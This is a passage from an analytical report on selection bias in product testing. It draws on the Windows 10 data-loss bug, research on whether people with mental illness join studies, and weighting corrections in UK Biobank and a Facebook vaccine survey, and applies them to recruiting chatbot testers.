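Microsoft said that users reported data loss in "one one-hundredth of one percent" of installations, or one in 10,000. The true rate may have been higher, because some people may have lost files without noticing or without telling Microsoft. But people who go looking for updates may be more likely than others to have a second drive, so the rate might have fallen as the update spread. Windows 10 was running on more than 700 million devices, according to Microsoft's *Windows 10 Quality approach for a complex ecosystem* (2018). At a rate of one in 10,000, about 70,000 of them would have lost files.

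One in 10,000 of ESET's regular users had a combination of hardware and Windows version that no tester had. Stavova and colleagues called these combinations marginal, which is reasonable if the worst outcome is a slow computer but would be harder to justify if those users could lose their family photographs.

### How the warnings got lost

Insiders had found the fault. Thurrott's *Microsoft Has A Software Quality Problem* reports that some had described losing files as early as three months before the release, and that searching Feedback Hub for "documents deleted" brought up several such reports. But most had only 3 to 10 upvotes and appeared below thousands of other comments, such as requests to make File Explorer look more modern.

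Feedback Hub used upvotes to show how many people had the same problem. MacSurfer's *Windows 10 1809 bungle* explains that this worked only if users searched existing reports, recognised their problem in one, and upvoted it instead of writing a new report. In 2017, Microsoft had added a feature called Collections to group similar reports automatically and add up their votes. According to Rafael Rivera, who follows Microsoft closely, Collections failed to group the reports of lost files, so they were "buried in the noise".

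Better grouping would have helped, but the more basic flaw is that a vote count measures how many people share a problem, not how badly it hurts them. Anyone who uses File Explorer can vote for a new design, but only someone who has lost files is likely to vote for a report about lost files. A rare but serious problem will therefore rank below a common annoyance even if everyone it affects votes.

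Windows Central's *How a major bug in the Windows 10 October 2018 Update slipped past Microsoft* gives a different explanation, from unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said that engineers saw the reports but mistook them for an older, harmless problem. For about two years, a few people a month had complained that an update had deleted their files. When Microsoft investigated the early cases, it found that Windows had signed these people in to a temporary account with an empty documents folder, and that their files were safe in their usual account. Microsoft added a message to explain this and considered the issue settled. Insiders who later did lose files described the same symptom, and because they didn't know the cause, they couldn't point out the difference.

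The two explanations could both be true, since some engineers may have misread the reports while others never saw them. Microsoft's response at least partly supports the first. The company said it wanted to monitor the most damaging problems better "even when feedback volume is low", which suggests that the small number of reports contributed to the failure.

On either account, testers had reported the problem and Microsoft didn't act on it. For a test to prevent harm, a tester has to encounter the fault and report it, and then someone at the company has to notice the report and understand how serious it is. Recruiting more testers mainly makes it more likely that someone will encounter and report the fault. If Microsoft had doubled the number of Insiders, the reports of lost files would probably have received about twice as many votes, but so would requests for cosmetic changes to File Explorer,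 and the ranking would have stayed the same. OpenAI's failure with HH came later in the process, when managers knew about their expert testers' objections and overruled them.

Microsoft's automatic measurements were no better suited to finding a rare disaster. Liles and Mauceri describe a dashboard of just over 1,000 measures that Windows managers reviewed several times a week, starting with the areas furthest from their targets. Most of the examples are averages or success rates. One measure, the rate at which the Edge browser failed to open a new tab, met its target if it averaged 0.15% or less over seven days. That limit is 15 times the reported rate of file loss. Microsoft would presumably set a much stricter limit for file loss, but it would first have to think of measuring it. If an update deletes a folder just as its code instructs, error-monitoring software may well treat the update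 as successful.

### What Microsoft changed

On 9 October 2018, Microsoft added a question to Feedback Hub about how severe a problem was and how it affected the user. Softpedia describes a scale from 1 to 5, with 5 the most critical, while Windows Central says 1 to 10. The question appeared only in English at first. Both outlets expected some users to exaggerate, which would make the ratings less useful, but even a crude rating should distinguish lost documents from complaints about how File Explorer looks.

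A severity rating would have done less to prevent the mistake that Windows Central describes. People who landed in a temporary account also believed that Windows had deleted their files, so they would have chosen the highest rating too. To tell a temporary account from a real deletion, an engineer would have needed to ask them to look for the files in their usual account. A chatbot company needs to follow up in the same way, because a short report that the model encouraged someone's delusion could describe a crisis, a piece of fiction or a tester pretending to be ill.

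Microsoft began releasing the update again on 13 November. Microsoft's *Resuming the rollout of the Windows 10 October 2018 Update* (2018) reports no further evidence of data loss among Insiders or on the millions of devices that already had the update. In its post on quality the same day, Microsoft said it was still trying to get better at detecting serious problems that produce few reports. It also said that customer service calls had been falling for three years and that the April update had the best user ratings of any version of Windows 10. Even if both claims are accurate, they are almost no help in detecting a fault that affects one installation in 10,000.

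By the following April, Microsoft was using machine learning to sort about 20,000 pieces of feedback a day and pick out serious problems that few people had reported. Microsoft's *Improving the Windows 10 update experience with control, quality and transparency* (2019) says that this cut detection time from days to hours, but gives no figure for how many problems the system missed. Microsoft had made the most progress with data loss, a problem it had just experienced. New kinds of harm are harder to detect this way. Dai and colleagues found that topic categories learned from r/ChatGPT's first months never flagged therapy.

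Microsoft also kept the next update in Release Preview longer before offering it to the public. This gave testers more time with the finished version, although in 2018 some had reported the fault months before the release and their reports had made no difference.

In the wider release, Microsoft used another machine learning model to choose which devices to update first, favouring those likely to have a good experience. This protects people whose computers might have trouble, but early results will tend to look better than later ones. A chatbot company that gave a new model first to the users least likely to come to harm would face the same problem, and would have to watch for harm again each time it widened access.

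Microsoft (2026) announced a reorganisation of its tester programme into two main channels, Beta and Experimental. Beta testers would get every announced feature when they installed an update, whereas previously Microsoft had switched some features on gradually. This makes a lack of fault reports easier to interpret, since a tester who never had a feature can't report a fault in it. Experimental testers can choose which features to try, so they self-select twice, first by joining the programme and then by choosing features.

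The redesigned Feedback Hub also lets people choose whether a report is public or private, according to Thurrott's *Windows Insider Feedback Hub Gets a New Design and Simpler Submission Flow*. A similar choice could matter a good deal in a chatbot test, because few people would want to describe a suicidal crisis where other testers can read it. But testers can't vote for reports they can't see, so the company would have to judge each private report on its content.

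## Whether people with mental illness volunteer for studies

A private way to report a crisis helps only if people who have crises join the test. Health researchers have studied whether people with mental illness volunteer. They can check this unusually well in Denmark and Norway, where each resident's identification number links to national health registers, so they can look up the diagnoses of people who ignored an invitation as well as those who accepted.

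The results are mixed. People with psychiatric diagnoses tended not to take part in a Danish health survey, while people treated for mental health problems were more likely than others to join a Norwegian one. In south London, most patients with psychosis, an illness that can involve delusions and hallucinations, were open to taking part in research when asked, but staff had asked only a fifth.

### A Danish survey that patients avoided

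*Impact of non-participation bias due to psychiatric illness on mortality* (Rygner, Ellervik and colleagues, 2024) examines a general health survey in the Danish municipality of Naestved. Between 2010 and 2013, the organisers invited all Danish citizens there over 30 and a quarter of those aged 20 to 30. Participants filled in a questionnaire and then went to the local hospital for an examination and blood and urine tests. Of the 49,707 people invited, 21,203 (42.7%) took part.

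Psychiatric hospitals and clinics had recorded a diagnosis for 3.9% of participants and 8.6% of non-participants. The gap was wider for schizophrenia and related psychotic disorders, at about 0.3% against 1.1%. Part of the gap arose because patients were more often unmarried or less educated, and people in those groups were less likely to join regardless of their health. After adjusting for these differences, the researchers found that the odds of not joining (the chance of not joining divided by the chance of joining) were still about three times as high for people with a psychotic disorder as for people with no psychiatric diagnosis. The odds were also about three times as high for people with a substance use disorder.

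Patients with more psychiatric admissions were also less likely to join. Among people with a psychiatric diagnosis, 27% of those who had never been in a psychiatric hospital took part, compared with 19% of those admitted three or more times.

Comparing participants with non-participants can make a shortfall look larger than it is. *Prevalence of Serious Psychiatric Morbidity in Attenders and Nonattenders* (Hansen, Jacobsen and Arnesen, 2001) found that psychiatric disorders were 2.5 times as common among people who skipped a health survey in Tromsø, Norway, as among those who attended. Yet people with these disorders were only about 20% less likely to attend. A company assembling a test cohort should compare participants with everyone invited. The Danish shortfall is still large on that comparison, with psychotic disorders in 74 of every 10,000 people invited but only 26 of every 10,000 participants.

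### A Norwegian survey that patients joined

*Characteristics of participants and nonparticipants in a population based diagnostic survey* (Knudsen, Skogen and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in the Norwegian county of Trøndelag that was openly about mental illness. The researchers invited 16,599 people to a diagnostic interview for mental and substance use disorders and offered a gift card worth about $30. Of those invited, 25.4% took part. Most interviews were face to face until the COVID-19 pandemic, when many moved to the telephone.

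Participants were more likely than non-participants to have received outpatient treatment from specialist mental health services (20.8% against 16.9%) and to have seen a family doctor or emergency doctor about their mental health (51.4% against 48.2%). Both gaps widened when the researchers adjusted for age, sex, marital status, education and income. The records cover several years after the invitation as well as before it, so some participants may have sought help because the interview made them think about their symptoms.

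Everyone invited had already taken part in HUNT, a large general health survey, and agreed to further contact. HUNT underrepresented people with some mental illnesses. Depending on age and sex, anxiety and depression were up to 20% more common in the county's population than among HUNT participants, and diagnosed alcohol abuse was twice as common. However, people with depression were more likely to take part in the interview study. Specialists had diagnosed depression in 5.9% of those invited and 7.2% of those interviewed, a relative increase of about a fifth. The two biases may therefore have cancelled out, leaving roughly the right share of people with depression in the final sample.

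Knudsen and colleagues report no association between psychosis and taking part. But specialist services had recorded a psychotic disorder for only 10 participants and 46 non-participants, so people with psychosis could have been moderately more likely than others to take part, or much less likely. Family doctors had recorded psychosis for 3.8% of each group. That is about eleven times the share recorded by specialist services, so many of these entries probably describe something else.

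The counts in the two studies allow a comparison of participation rates by diagnosis:

| Group | Took part in Danish health survey | Took part in Norwegian interview |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone invited | 42.7% | 25.4% |
| Psychotic disorders | 15.2% (56 of 369) | 17.9% (10 of 56) |
| Substance use disorders | 17.5% (35 of 200) | 16.7% (35 of 209) |
| Personality disorders | 25.0% (31 of 124) | 30.6% (92 of 301) |
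| Depression | 29.6% (249 of 842) | 31.0% (305 of 985) |
| Anxiety and stress disorders | 30.0% (285 of 950) | 29.9% (452 of 1,513) |
| Bipolar disorder | 33.1% (45 of 136) | 38.3% (49 of 128) |
| Eating disorders | 51.5% (53 of 103) | 29.6% (34 of 115) |

The two studies disagree less than they first appear to. In both, people with psychotic or substance use disorders joined less often than average. About 30% of people with depression or anxiety joined in each study, which was well below average in Denmark but above it in Norway. In the Norwegian study, the shortfall among people with substance use disorders largely disappeared after adjustment for income, education and similar traits. But a cohort that lacks these people can't show what happens to them, whether they stayed away because of illness or poverty.

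People with eating disorders joined the Danish survey at a higher rate than average, but there were only 103 of them, so the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, volunteer testers might be more likely to reveal bad diet advice than encouragement of delusions.

### Patients whom nobody asked

Both Nordic studies invited people regardless of diagnosis, whereas research on psychosis often recruits through clinicians, who decide whom to ask. *What proportion of patients with psychosis is willing to take part* (Patel, Oduola and colleagues, 2017) examined the records of 5,787 patients with psychotic disorders in south London. Clinicians there can ask patients whether researchers may contact them about future studies. They had asked 1,187 of the patients (20.5%), and 773 of those asked (65.1%) agreed.

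Researchers could therefore contact 13% of the patients, close to the 15% of Danes with psychotic disorders who joined the Naestved survey. But all the Danes had been invited and most did not take part, whereas most of the Londoners were never asked. The comparison also somewhat overstates the Londoners' willingness to volunteer, because agreeing to a future telephone call is much easier than going to a hospital for blood tests.

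The patients whom clinicians had asked were somewhat less ill. Over the following six months, 8.0% of them were compulsorily admitted to hospital, compared with 9.6% of the others. Their average score on a 48-point severity scale was 11.7, compared with 12.6 for the others, though only about half the patients had a score. The difference in compulsory admissions was statistically significant only after adjusting for earlier admissions. Staff had more opportunities to ask patients who were often in hospital, which partly hid their preference for asking healthier ones. Patients who agreed were not clearly more or less ill than those who refused. Patel and colleagues suggest that staff expected less ill patients to cope better with research, or doubted that the most ill could give valid consent.

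*Research assistants’ experiences recruiting patients with psychosis into clinical trials* similarly describes patients who wanted to take part and clinical teams that sometimes referred patients selectively or not at all. According to *Consent to discuss participation in research*, clinicians who also hold academic posts refer more patients, so participants often come from a small number of clinicians. Some British health services try to avoid this by giving every patient the right to hear about relevant studies, which *Informing National Health Service patients about participation in clinical research* (Henshall, Potts and colleagues, 2020) calls an "opt-out" approach.

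Giving clinicians less choice doesn't remove the bias, however. *The Representativeness of Participants With Severe Mental Illness* (Lally, Watkins and colleagues, 2018) examined a south London trial of a programme to improve the physical health of people with psychosis. Recruiters approached clinicians in random order, then their patients in random order. The 293 participants still averaged 7.16 on the same severity scale, against 9.09 for 774 eligible patients of the same clinicians. Some of the gap may exist because researchers scored the participants and clinicians scored everyone else, but at least some of it probably came from patients' own decisions.

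The main difference was that participants had fewer problems with thinking, relationships and daily tasks than the comparison group. They were no less likely to have hallucinations or delusions, which were at least mild in 41% of participants and 37% of the comparison group. This is encouraging for chatbot testing because it suggests that people with active delusions can still be organised enough to join a study.

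### Whether the patients who join resemble the rest

Giving extra weight to the few people with psychosis who join a test helps only if they resemble those who stay away, and the Danish survey gives reason to doubt that they do. Rygner and colleagues followed participants and non-participants for five years, counting people as mentally ill if they had a psychiatric diagnosis or at least three prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. Among the mentally ill, 4.5% of participants died, compared with 18.9% of non-participants.

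Age and other differences explain some of this gap, but adjusting for them did not remove it. Mentally ill participants died at 1.23 times the rate of other participants, while mentally ill non-participants died at about 1.5 times the rate of other non-participants. A study of only the participants would therefore have underestimated both the death rate and how much mental illness adds to the risk of death.

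Non-participation distorts other relationships less. Lundberg, Damström Thakker and colleagues (2005), in *Determinants of non-participation*, found that psychiatric hospital care in Stockholm had similar links to social and economic data from population registers for participants and non-participants. Momen, Lasgaard and colleagues, in *Representativeness of survey participants in relation to mental disorders*, found that mental disorders had similar links to nine groups of physical disease among people who answered a Danish health questionnaire and in the whole population eligible for it.

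A company would want to know how much more a flattering model harms people prone to delusion than it harms others. Because this is a comparison between groups, the difference might be the same among volunteers as among all users, even if few volunteers are ill. But it might not be if the patients who join are those with a friend or doctor who notices when a conversation with the chatbot has gone wrong.

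### Topic, severity and timing

The studies' results may conflict because people with mental illness avoid general health research but join research about mental health, unless they are severely ill or in crisis at the time. The evidence is strongest that severe illness reduces participation, mixed on whether the study's topic matters, and weak on whether being in crisis at the time does.

UK Biobank, a health study whose half a million volunteers were healthier than the British public, offers some evidence that a study's topic affects who volunteers, because it later invited the same people to further studies. *Mental health in UK Biobank* (Davis, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) reports that 46% of those emailed about a mental health questionnaire completed it, and that 21% of those who completed it had been diagnosed with depression, the same share as in a national survey. *Quantifying bias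 in psychological and physical health in the UK Biobank* (Lyall, Quinn and colleagues, 2022) reports that volunteers who came for brain and body scans had been slightly less prone to depression when they first joined than those who didn't come. The same pool of volunteers therefore produced different samples for different studies, but topic may not be the only reason, since filling in a questionnaire at home takes much less effort than going for a scan.

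A second invitation doesn't by itself attract people with poor mental health. *Assessment of selection bias due to dropouts in the follow-up* reports that people with poor mental health were more likely to drop out of a general health survey in southern Sweden.

The Stockholm survey that Lundberg and colleagues studied counts against the idea that a survey's topic draws in people with mental illness. It was about mental health, work and relationships, and 53% of the people approached answered. *Severity of Depression, Anxious Distress and the Risk of Cardiovascular Disease* reports that people with no earlier psychiatric diagnosis from a hospital stay were more likely to take part. The second round, three years later, again drew fewer people with a previous diagnosis. Severity of illness may explain why the Norwegian results differ. The Stockholm researchers counted people who had been ill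 enough to stay in hospital, whereas the excess of participants with mental illness in Norway consisted largely of outpatients and people who had seen a family doctor. Interest in the subject may draw in people with milder illness but not the most ill.

Severity also affects participation outside research. According to *Participation in a Swedish cervical cancer screening program among women*, about 71% of women with psychotic disorders attended screening, compared with 86% of women with mood disorders and 88.5% of a comparison group. By contrast, *Non-participation in a field survey with respect to psychiatric disorders* (2008) found that the particular disorder made no difference to participation. It followed people born in northern Finland in 1966 through two questionnaires and a clinical examination, and those who had been treated in hospital for psychiatric disorders took part less at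 every stage. Since all of them had needed hospital treatment, though, the study can't show whether milder illness would have had a smaller effect.

Among Norwegians with a psychiatric hospital stay within a month of their invitation, 5 of 29 took part (17%), compared with 137 of 475 (29%) among those with a stay more than a year before or after it. This difference fits the explanation, but five people are too few to rely on. Outpatient treatment within the same month did not deter people, since 33% of those patients joined. In London, patients were more willing in hospital, where 93.8% agreed to future contact, compared with 57.9% of outpatients. The London patients only had to say yes to a member of staff, who may have asked several times, and some may have found it hard to refuse.

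Effort is one of two other influences that probably matter as much as timing. The questionnaire that Momen and colleagues studied needed no hospital visit, and its shortfall was much smaller than Naestved's. Of those who answered, 8.2% had a psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 10.4% of everyone eligible.

Another difference between studies is whether researchers approach people or people find the study themselves. Kaźmierczak, Zajenkowska and colleagues (2023), in *Self-selection biases in psychological studies*, found that people in Poland who had applied on their own for paid psychology studies had more symptoms of personality disorder than people who had never applied. *Failure to account for psychiatric symptoms* reports more anxiety and depression among British participants in psychology studies than in national surveys. A public call for chatbot testers is closer to how these studies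 recruited than to a letter sent to every resident of Naestved.

### What to expect from a call for AI testers

A call aimed at enthusiasts, such as Google's request for power users, would probably bring in few people with severe psychosis or substance use disorders. It is harder to predict how many people with milder anxiety or depression would join. A call that doesn't mention mental health gives them no special reason to apply, but testing a chatbot at home takes little effort, and people who answer open calls may already be more anxious than average.

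Dependence could have the opposite effect and make people more likely to be selected. Someone who talks to a chatbot for six hours a day because they have become attached to it is a power user by ordinary measures. A company that selects for heavy use might therefore recruit too many dependent users and mistake them for technology enthusiasts. Choosing among applicants would add another bias, because staff would naturally favour clear, well-organised answers on application forms, much as clinicians favoured patients who seemed likely to cope.

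A call for volunteers that mentions emotional use, for example by asking for people who talk to ChatGPT when they feel low, should attract more people with depression, anxiety or past treatment. If the Norwegian pattern holds, they could be more common in the cohort than among users generally. The test would then exaggerate the average harm, unless the company asked about mental health and corrected for it. For finding harm to vulnerable users, it is still better to recruit too many of them than none, because weighting can correct only for having too many.

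Such a call would still miss many people at risk of delusion. Some would be too ill to join. Others would not recognise themselves in the description. A man who believes a chatbot is revealing the structure of the universe to him would probably call this research rather than emotional support. And people like Torres, who fall ill for the first time while using a chatbot, have no diagnosis to record in a register or on an application form.

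Recruiting through clinics would reach more people with diagnosed psychosis, but clinicians would probably refer the less ill patients unless the company arranged for every eligible patient to hear about the test.

A company could check these predictions cheaply by issuing both kinds of call and giving everyone who joined the same short questionnaire on anxiety, depression and unusual beliefs. It could then compare their answers with national surveys and with the answers of ordinary users who agreed to complete the questionnaire.

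## Correcting volunteer samples by weighting: UK Biobank and a vaccine survey

A company that knows how its testers differ from its users can try to correct the results by giving some testers more weight than others. Researchers have done this with two very large samples and had good enough population figures to check how well it worked. In UK Biobank, weighting removed most of the bias they could measure. A weighted 2021 survey of Facebook users still overestimated the share of American adults who had received a COVID-19 vaccine by 17 percentage points.

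### Who joined UK Biobank

Between 2006 and 2010, UK Biobank wrote to 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69 who lived within about 40 km of one of its 22 assessment centres. About 503,000 (5.5%) joined. Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants*, found that people aged 60 or over were three times as likely to join as people aged 40 to 44, and that people in the least deprived areas were more than twice as likely to join as people in the most deprived. At ages 70 to 74, participants' death rate was 46% below the national rate for men and 56% below for women.

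Van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2024), in *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*, compared UK Biobank participants with the 2011 census, which had a 95% response rate. From a random 5% of census records, they kept the 687,491 people who were of eligible age and lived near the assessment centres. Of these, 9.3% reported poor health, compared with 4.4% of UK Biobank participants, even though the participants were about three and a half years older on average.

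People in poor health were therefore about half as common in the cohort as they should have been. But the cohort was large enough to still include more than 21,000 of them, so the researchers had plenty of people to give extra weight to.

### How volunteering can reverse an association

Researchers mostly use UK Biobank to study how one thing is related to another, such as smoking to cancer, and rarely to find out how common poor health is. A shortage of ill volunteers can distort these relationships too. In the census, people born before 1950 were about 5 percentage points more likely than younger people to report poor health, while in UK Biobank they were about half a point less likely. Anyone relying on the volunteers would have concluded that health improves slightly with age.

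An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a study invites 100,000 younger people, 7% of whom are in poor health, and 100,000 older people, 12% of whom are in poor health. Of the people in poor health, 2.5% join, whatever their age. Of the healthy people, 8% of the older group join, many of whom are retired and have free time, but only 4% of the younger group do.

| Group | Invited | Rate of joining | Volunteers | Weight | Volunteers × weight |
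|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, poor health | 7,000 | 2.5% | 175 | 40 | 7,000 |
| Younger, healthy | 93,000 | 4% | 3,720 | 25 | 93,000 |
| Older, poor health | 12,000 | 2.5% | 300 | 40 | 12,000 |
| Older, healthy | 88,000 | 8% | 7,040 | 12.5 | 88,000 |

Among the volunteers, 4.5% of the younger people are in poor health (175 of 3,895), compared with 4.1% of the older people (300 of 7,340). The association between age and poor health reverses because healthy older people join so readily.

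Something similar could happen in a chatbot test. If healthy heavy users volunteer eagerly and troubled heavy users stay away, heavy users in the test could seem to be doing better than light users, even if heavy users in general are doing worse.

Volunteering can also weaken an association without reversing it. In the census, people in poor health were about 50 percentage points less likely than others to have paid work, but in UK Biobank the gap was 30 points. Van Alten and colleagues tested 21 associations and found that volunteering had biased every one.

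Fry and colleagues had been more optimistic. They accepted that UK Biobank could not show how common a disease was, but thought that the links it showed between causes and diseases could still hold widely. The 21 associations don't entirely refute this, because they concern traits such as age, health, work and home ownership, which strongly affect who joins. Bias should be worst for such traits and might be much smaller for the link between a rare gene and a disease.

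But volunteering affects even genetic results. According to *Correcting for volunteer bias in GWAS increases SNP effect sizes*, sex appears, in data from UK Biobank and the DNA-testing company 23andMe, to be partly inherited through chromosomes other than the sex chromosomes. No known biological mechanism could produce this. It probably happens because some genes influence participation differently in men and women. The pattern doesn't appear in datasets that people enter more passively.

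### From participation rates to weights

In the invented example, the study can recover the true figures by giving each volunteer an inverse probability weight, which is 1 divided by the chance that someone like them would join. A person in poor health had a 2.5% chance of joining, so their weight is 1/0.025 = 40, and they represent themselves and 39 similar people who did not join. In the last column of the table, the weighted volunteers exactly match the people invited. Poor health is again more common among the older people, at 12% against 7%.

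In a real study, nobody knows these chances in advance. Van Alten and colleagues estimated them in four steps:

1. They looked for questions that UK Biobank and the census had asked in the same or similar words. These covered year of birth, sex, ethnicity, education, employment, region, home ownership, number of cars, self-reported health and whether the person lived alone.
2. They combined the UK Biobank and census records and marked which dataset each came from.
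3. They fitted a statistical model that used the shared answers to predict whether a record came from UK Biobank. The model could take account of combinations of traits, such as being both retired and in poor health, so it had 4,820 possible predictors. An automatic procedure called LASSO selected the useful ones.
4. They gave each participant a weight inversely proportional to the predicted chance of taking part.

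Only the relative sizes of the weights matter. To calculate a weighted average, a researcher multiplies each person's value by their weight, adds up the results and divides by the sum of the weights, so doubling every weight doesn't change the average.

Researchers often account for differences between groups by controlling for traits such as age. Van Alten and colleagues warn that this is not a valid substitute for weighting when the traits under study affect who takes part. In the invented example, both age and health affect who joins, so researchers cannot tell from the volunteers alone how many ill older people did not join. They need outside information about those people, which the census supplied for UK Biobank.

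Weighting makes results less precise, because they depend heavily on a few people with large weights. If one of those people happens to be unusual, the whole estimate moves. The effective sample size measures this cost. It is the size of a representative sample that would give the same precision as the weighted one:

effective sample size = n / (1 + CV²)

Here n is the number of participants, and CV is the standard deviation of their weights divided by the average weight. If everyone has the same weight, CV is 0 and weighting loses no precision. In the invented example, CV² is about 0.18, so the 11,235 volunteers give about as much precision as a representative sample of 9,560 people.

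### What weighting recovered in UK Biobank

Weighting raised the share of participants in poor health from 4.4% to 8.5%, close to the census figure of 9.3%. It removed 87% of the bias, on average, in associations between yes-or-no traits, such as having a job and being in poor health. For traits with several values, such as years of education, it removed 78%.

This was a fairly easy test, because the researchers checked the weights on the same traits they had used to build them. In a harder test, they built new weights for each association, leaving both of its traits out of the participation model. These weights removed about 69% of the bias.

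An AI company would be in a position more like this one, since nobody has a census of how many chatbot users are deluded or dependent. But 69% may still be too optimistic for a company, because when van Alten and colleagues left out age and health, their model still included employment and home ownership, which are closely related to both. A company would need to find something in its records that is as closely related to proneness to delusion.

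The weights also changed results for traits that the census doesn't cover. The weighted sample was heavier on average, more likely to smoke and in worse mental health. Its average score on an index of local deprivation rose from −1.32 to −0.41, where 0 is the UK average and higher scores mean more deprivation. These changes were all in the expected direction, but without census figures the researchers couldn't tell how much bias remained.

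Weighting changed most links between lifestyle and death only slightly, but the link with physical inactivity became much stronger. Before weighting, people who did no physical activity died at 1.34 times the rate of people who did more than 7.5 hours a week. After weighting, the figure was 2.03. The unweighted sample had apparently made inactivity look much less dangerous than it was.

Weighting reduced precision considerably. The formula puts the effective sample size at 200,810, or 41% of the 491,268 participants in the analysis. The loss also depends on the result being estimated. For associations between traits with several values, the effective size ranged from 24% to 41% of the original and averaged 32%. This loss was tolerable for UK Biobank because 32% of its sample is still about 157,000 people. A chatbot test with 1,000 volunteers and similarly uneven weights would have an effective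 sample size of about 320.

### A large survey that was 17 points out

In 2021, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi Group and Facebook ran a daily survey about COVID-19. Facebook invited a random sample of its active users through their news feeds, and about 250,000 people in the United States responded each week, reporting among other things whether they had had a COVID-19 vaccination. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, by Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, compares their responses with the official counts of first doses that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collected from the states.

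By mid-May, the survey's estimate was 17 points too high. Even if the official count was wrong by up to 5%, the error was still between 14 and 20 points. The usual formula, which allows only for chance, would give a margin of error of about 0.2 points. A poll by the news site Axios and the polling company Ipsos, with only about 1,000 people in each round, was about 4 points too high at that time. The official figure fell within that poll's margin of error in 10 of its 11 rounds.

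Facebook had weighted the responses in two stages. It first made the sample resemble its active users in age, gender and other attributes that had correlated with survey answers. It then matched the sample to American adults by state, age and gender. It did not weight by education or race. In late March, people with no education beyond high school made up 21% of the weighted sample but 39% of American adults, while people with postgraduate degrees made up 18% of the sample but 11% of adults.

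Education mattered because highly educated people were getting vaccinated sooner. In the US Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, 67% of people with postgraduate degrees had received a first dose by late March, compared with 39% of people with no education beyond high school. But if these rates are roughly right, correcting the Facebook survey's mix of education levels would have lowered its estimate by only about 3 points, when the error was 11. The Household Pulse had about 75,000 responses in each round and was weighted by education and race, but its estimate was still 14 points too high in May.

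Something else must have made vaccinated people more likely to respond. Bradley and colleagues suggest political partisanship and living in a rural area, which were both related to vaccination. Neither large survey asked about politics or weighted by where respondents lived within a state. People who make the effort to answer a health survey may also be more likely to get vaccinated, and questions about age or education would not capture that.

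The error also grew from a few points in January, though the kinds of people responding may not have changed. In January, vaccination depended largely on eligibility, but by May it depended more on whether people wanted a vaccine, which may be more closely related to their willingness to answer a survey. A sample that seems good enough at the start of a study can therefore become misleading even if the same kinds of people keep taking part.

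How Ipsos recruited people seems to have mattered more than how it weighted them. It chose addresses at random, invited residents to join a panel, and gave tablets and internet access to those who had none. About half of the panel members it approached for the poll responded. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one round of the poll using only age and gender, to roughly imitate Facebook's weights, its error grew by about 1 point, to 2 points. The Facebook survey's error at the time was 11 points.

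### Why a larger sample didn't help

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows that the error in any sample average is the product of three numbers:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

The term ρ measures data quality. It is the correlation, across the population, between being in the sample and the value being measured. It is positive if people with high values are more likely to be in the sample, and on average it is zero if the sample is random. The middle term measures data quantity, where N is the population size and n is the sample size. It is zero if the sample includes everyone. Problem difficulty is σ, the standard deviation of the values in the population. If everyone had the same value, σ would be zero and a sample of one person would be enough.

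The formula is exact and requires no assumptions about how people entered the sample, but it does assume that their answers are true. If some unvaccinated people said they were vaccinated, ρ would reflect both their false answers and who responded.

In *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) report that the Facebook survey's vaccination estimates averaged 51.2% between February and mid-May 2021, while the official figures averaged 39.6%, an error of 0.116. These averages can stand in for a single week's results. With 250,000 respondents and 255 million American adults, the quantity term is √(254,750,000/250,000), or about 32. For a yes-or-no question, σ is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the true share, which gives √(0.396 × 0.604), or about 0.49. Without the full formula's adjustment for weighting, ρ is 0.116/(32 × 0.49),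 or about 0.0074. Yang and colleagues calculated ρ week by week and got an average of 0.0073.

The survey reached only about one adult in a thousand each week, so the quantity term multiplies the correlation by 32. This makes a correlation of 0.007 large enough to matter, though it normally wouldn't be.

The same figures show that a quarter of a million responses measured vaccination only about as accurately as a random sample of 18 people would. A random sample of m people typically misses the true figure by about σ/√m, which equals the survey's error of 0.116 when m is (0.49/0.116)², or about 18. Bradley and colleagues call this number the bias-adjusted effective sample size, and found that it was below 10 in April.

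The ordinary effective sample size did not reflect this. Weighting had increased the variance of the Facebook survey's estimates by a factor of 1.4 to 1.5, so the ordinary formula would give an effective size of around 170,000. By that measure, the survey kept more than two-thirds of its size, while UK Biobank kept only 41% because its weights corrected for larger differences between people. A high effective sample size therefore doesn't show a company that weighting has worked, because the weights may have changed very little.

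Meng gives an even more extreme example from a large survey on the 2016 US presidential election. He estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between being in the sample and saying one would vote for Donald Trump. With the same correlation, a sample of 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would be no more accurate than a random sample of about 400.

A larger sample can even make matters worse by making a wrong answer look more certain. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), which applies Meng's method to the 2024 election, shows how fast this happens in a close race. If ρ and the fraction of the population sampled stay the same, the error measured in standard errors grows with the square root of the sample size, so an estimate from four times as many people is twice as many standard errors from the truth.

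For a chatbot company, a much smaller ρ could still matter. In the Danish health survey, 0.74% of the people invited had a psychotic disorder, but only 0.26% of participants did. If a cohort of 10,000 testers from a billion users had the same shortfall, ρ would be only about −0.0002, but people with a psychotic disorder would be about 65% less common in the cohort than among users.

If a product gains users who are like the existing ones and have the same relative chances of joining the cohort, ρ shrinks as the population grows and the error stays the same. Growth alone therefore doesn't make a cohort worse, but a tiny ρ doesn't guarantee a tiny error.

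### What the Facebook survey could still measure

Yang and colleagues found that the same survey measured differences in vaccination rates much better than the rates themselves. Its median effective sample size was 15 for the share of adults with a vaccine, but about 10,000 for the weekly change in that share and about 2,000 for the difference between men and women. Much of the error was the same in both figures being compared, so subtracting one from the other removed it.

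Bradley and colleagues, however, warned against using the survey to track changes, because its error had grown over time. Both findings can be right, because the weekly errors were small but mostly in the same direction, so they added up. The survey typically overstated each week's increase by less than 1 point, compared with an error of 13 points in the level. Between February and mid-May, its estimate rose by 56 points and the official figure by 46, so it exaggerated the increase by about a fifth. It also put the gap between men and women at 5 points instead of 7.

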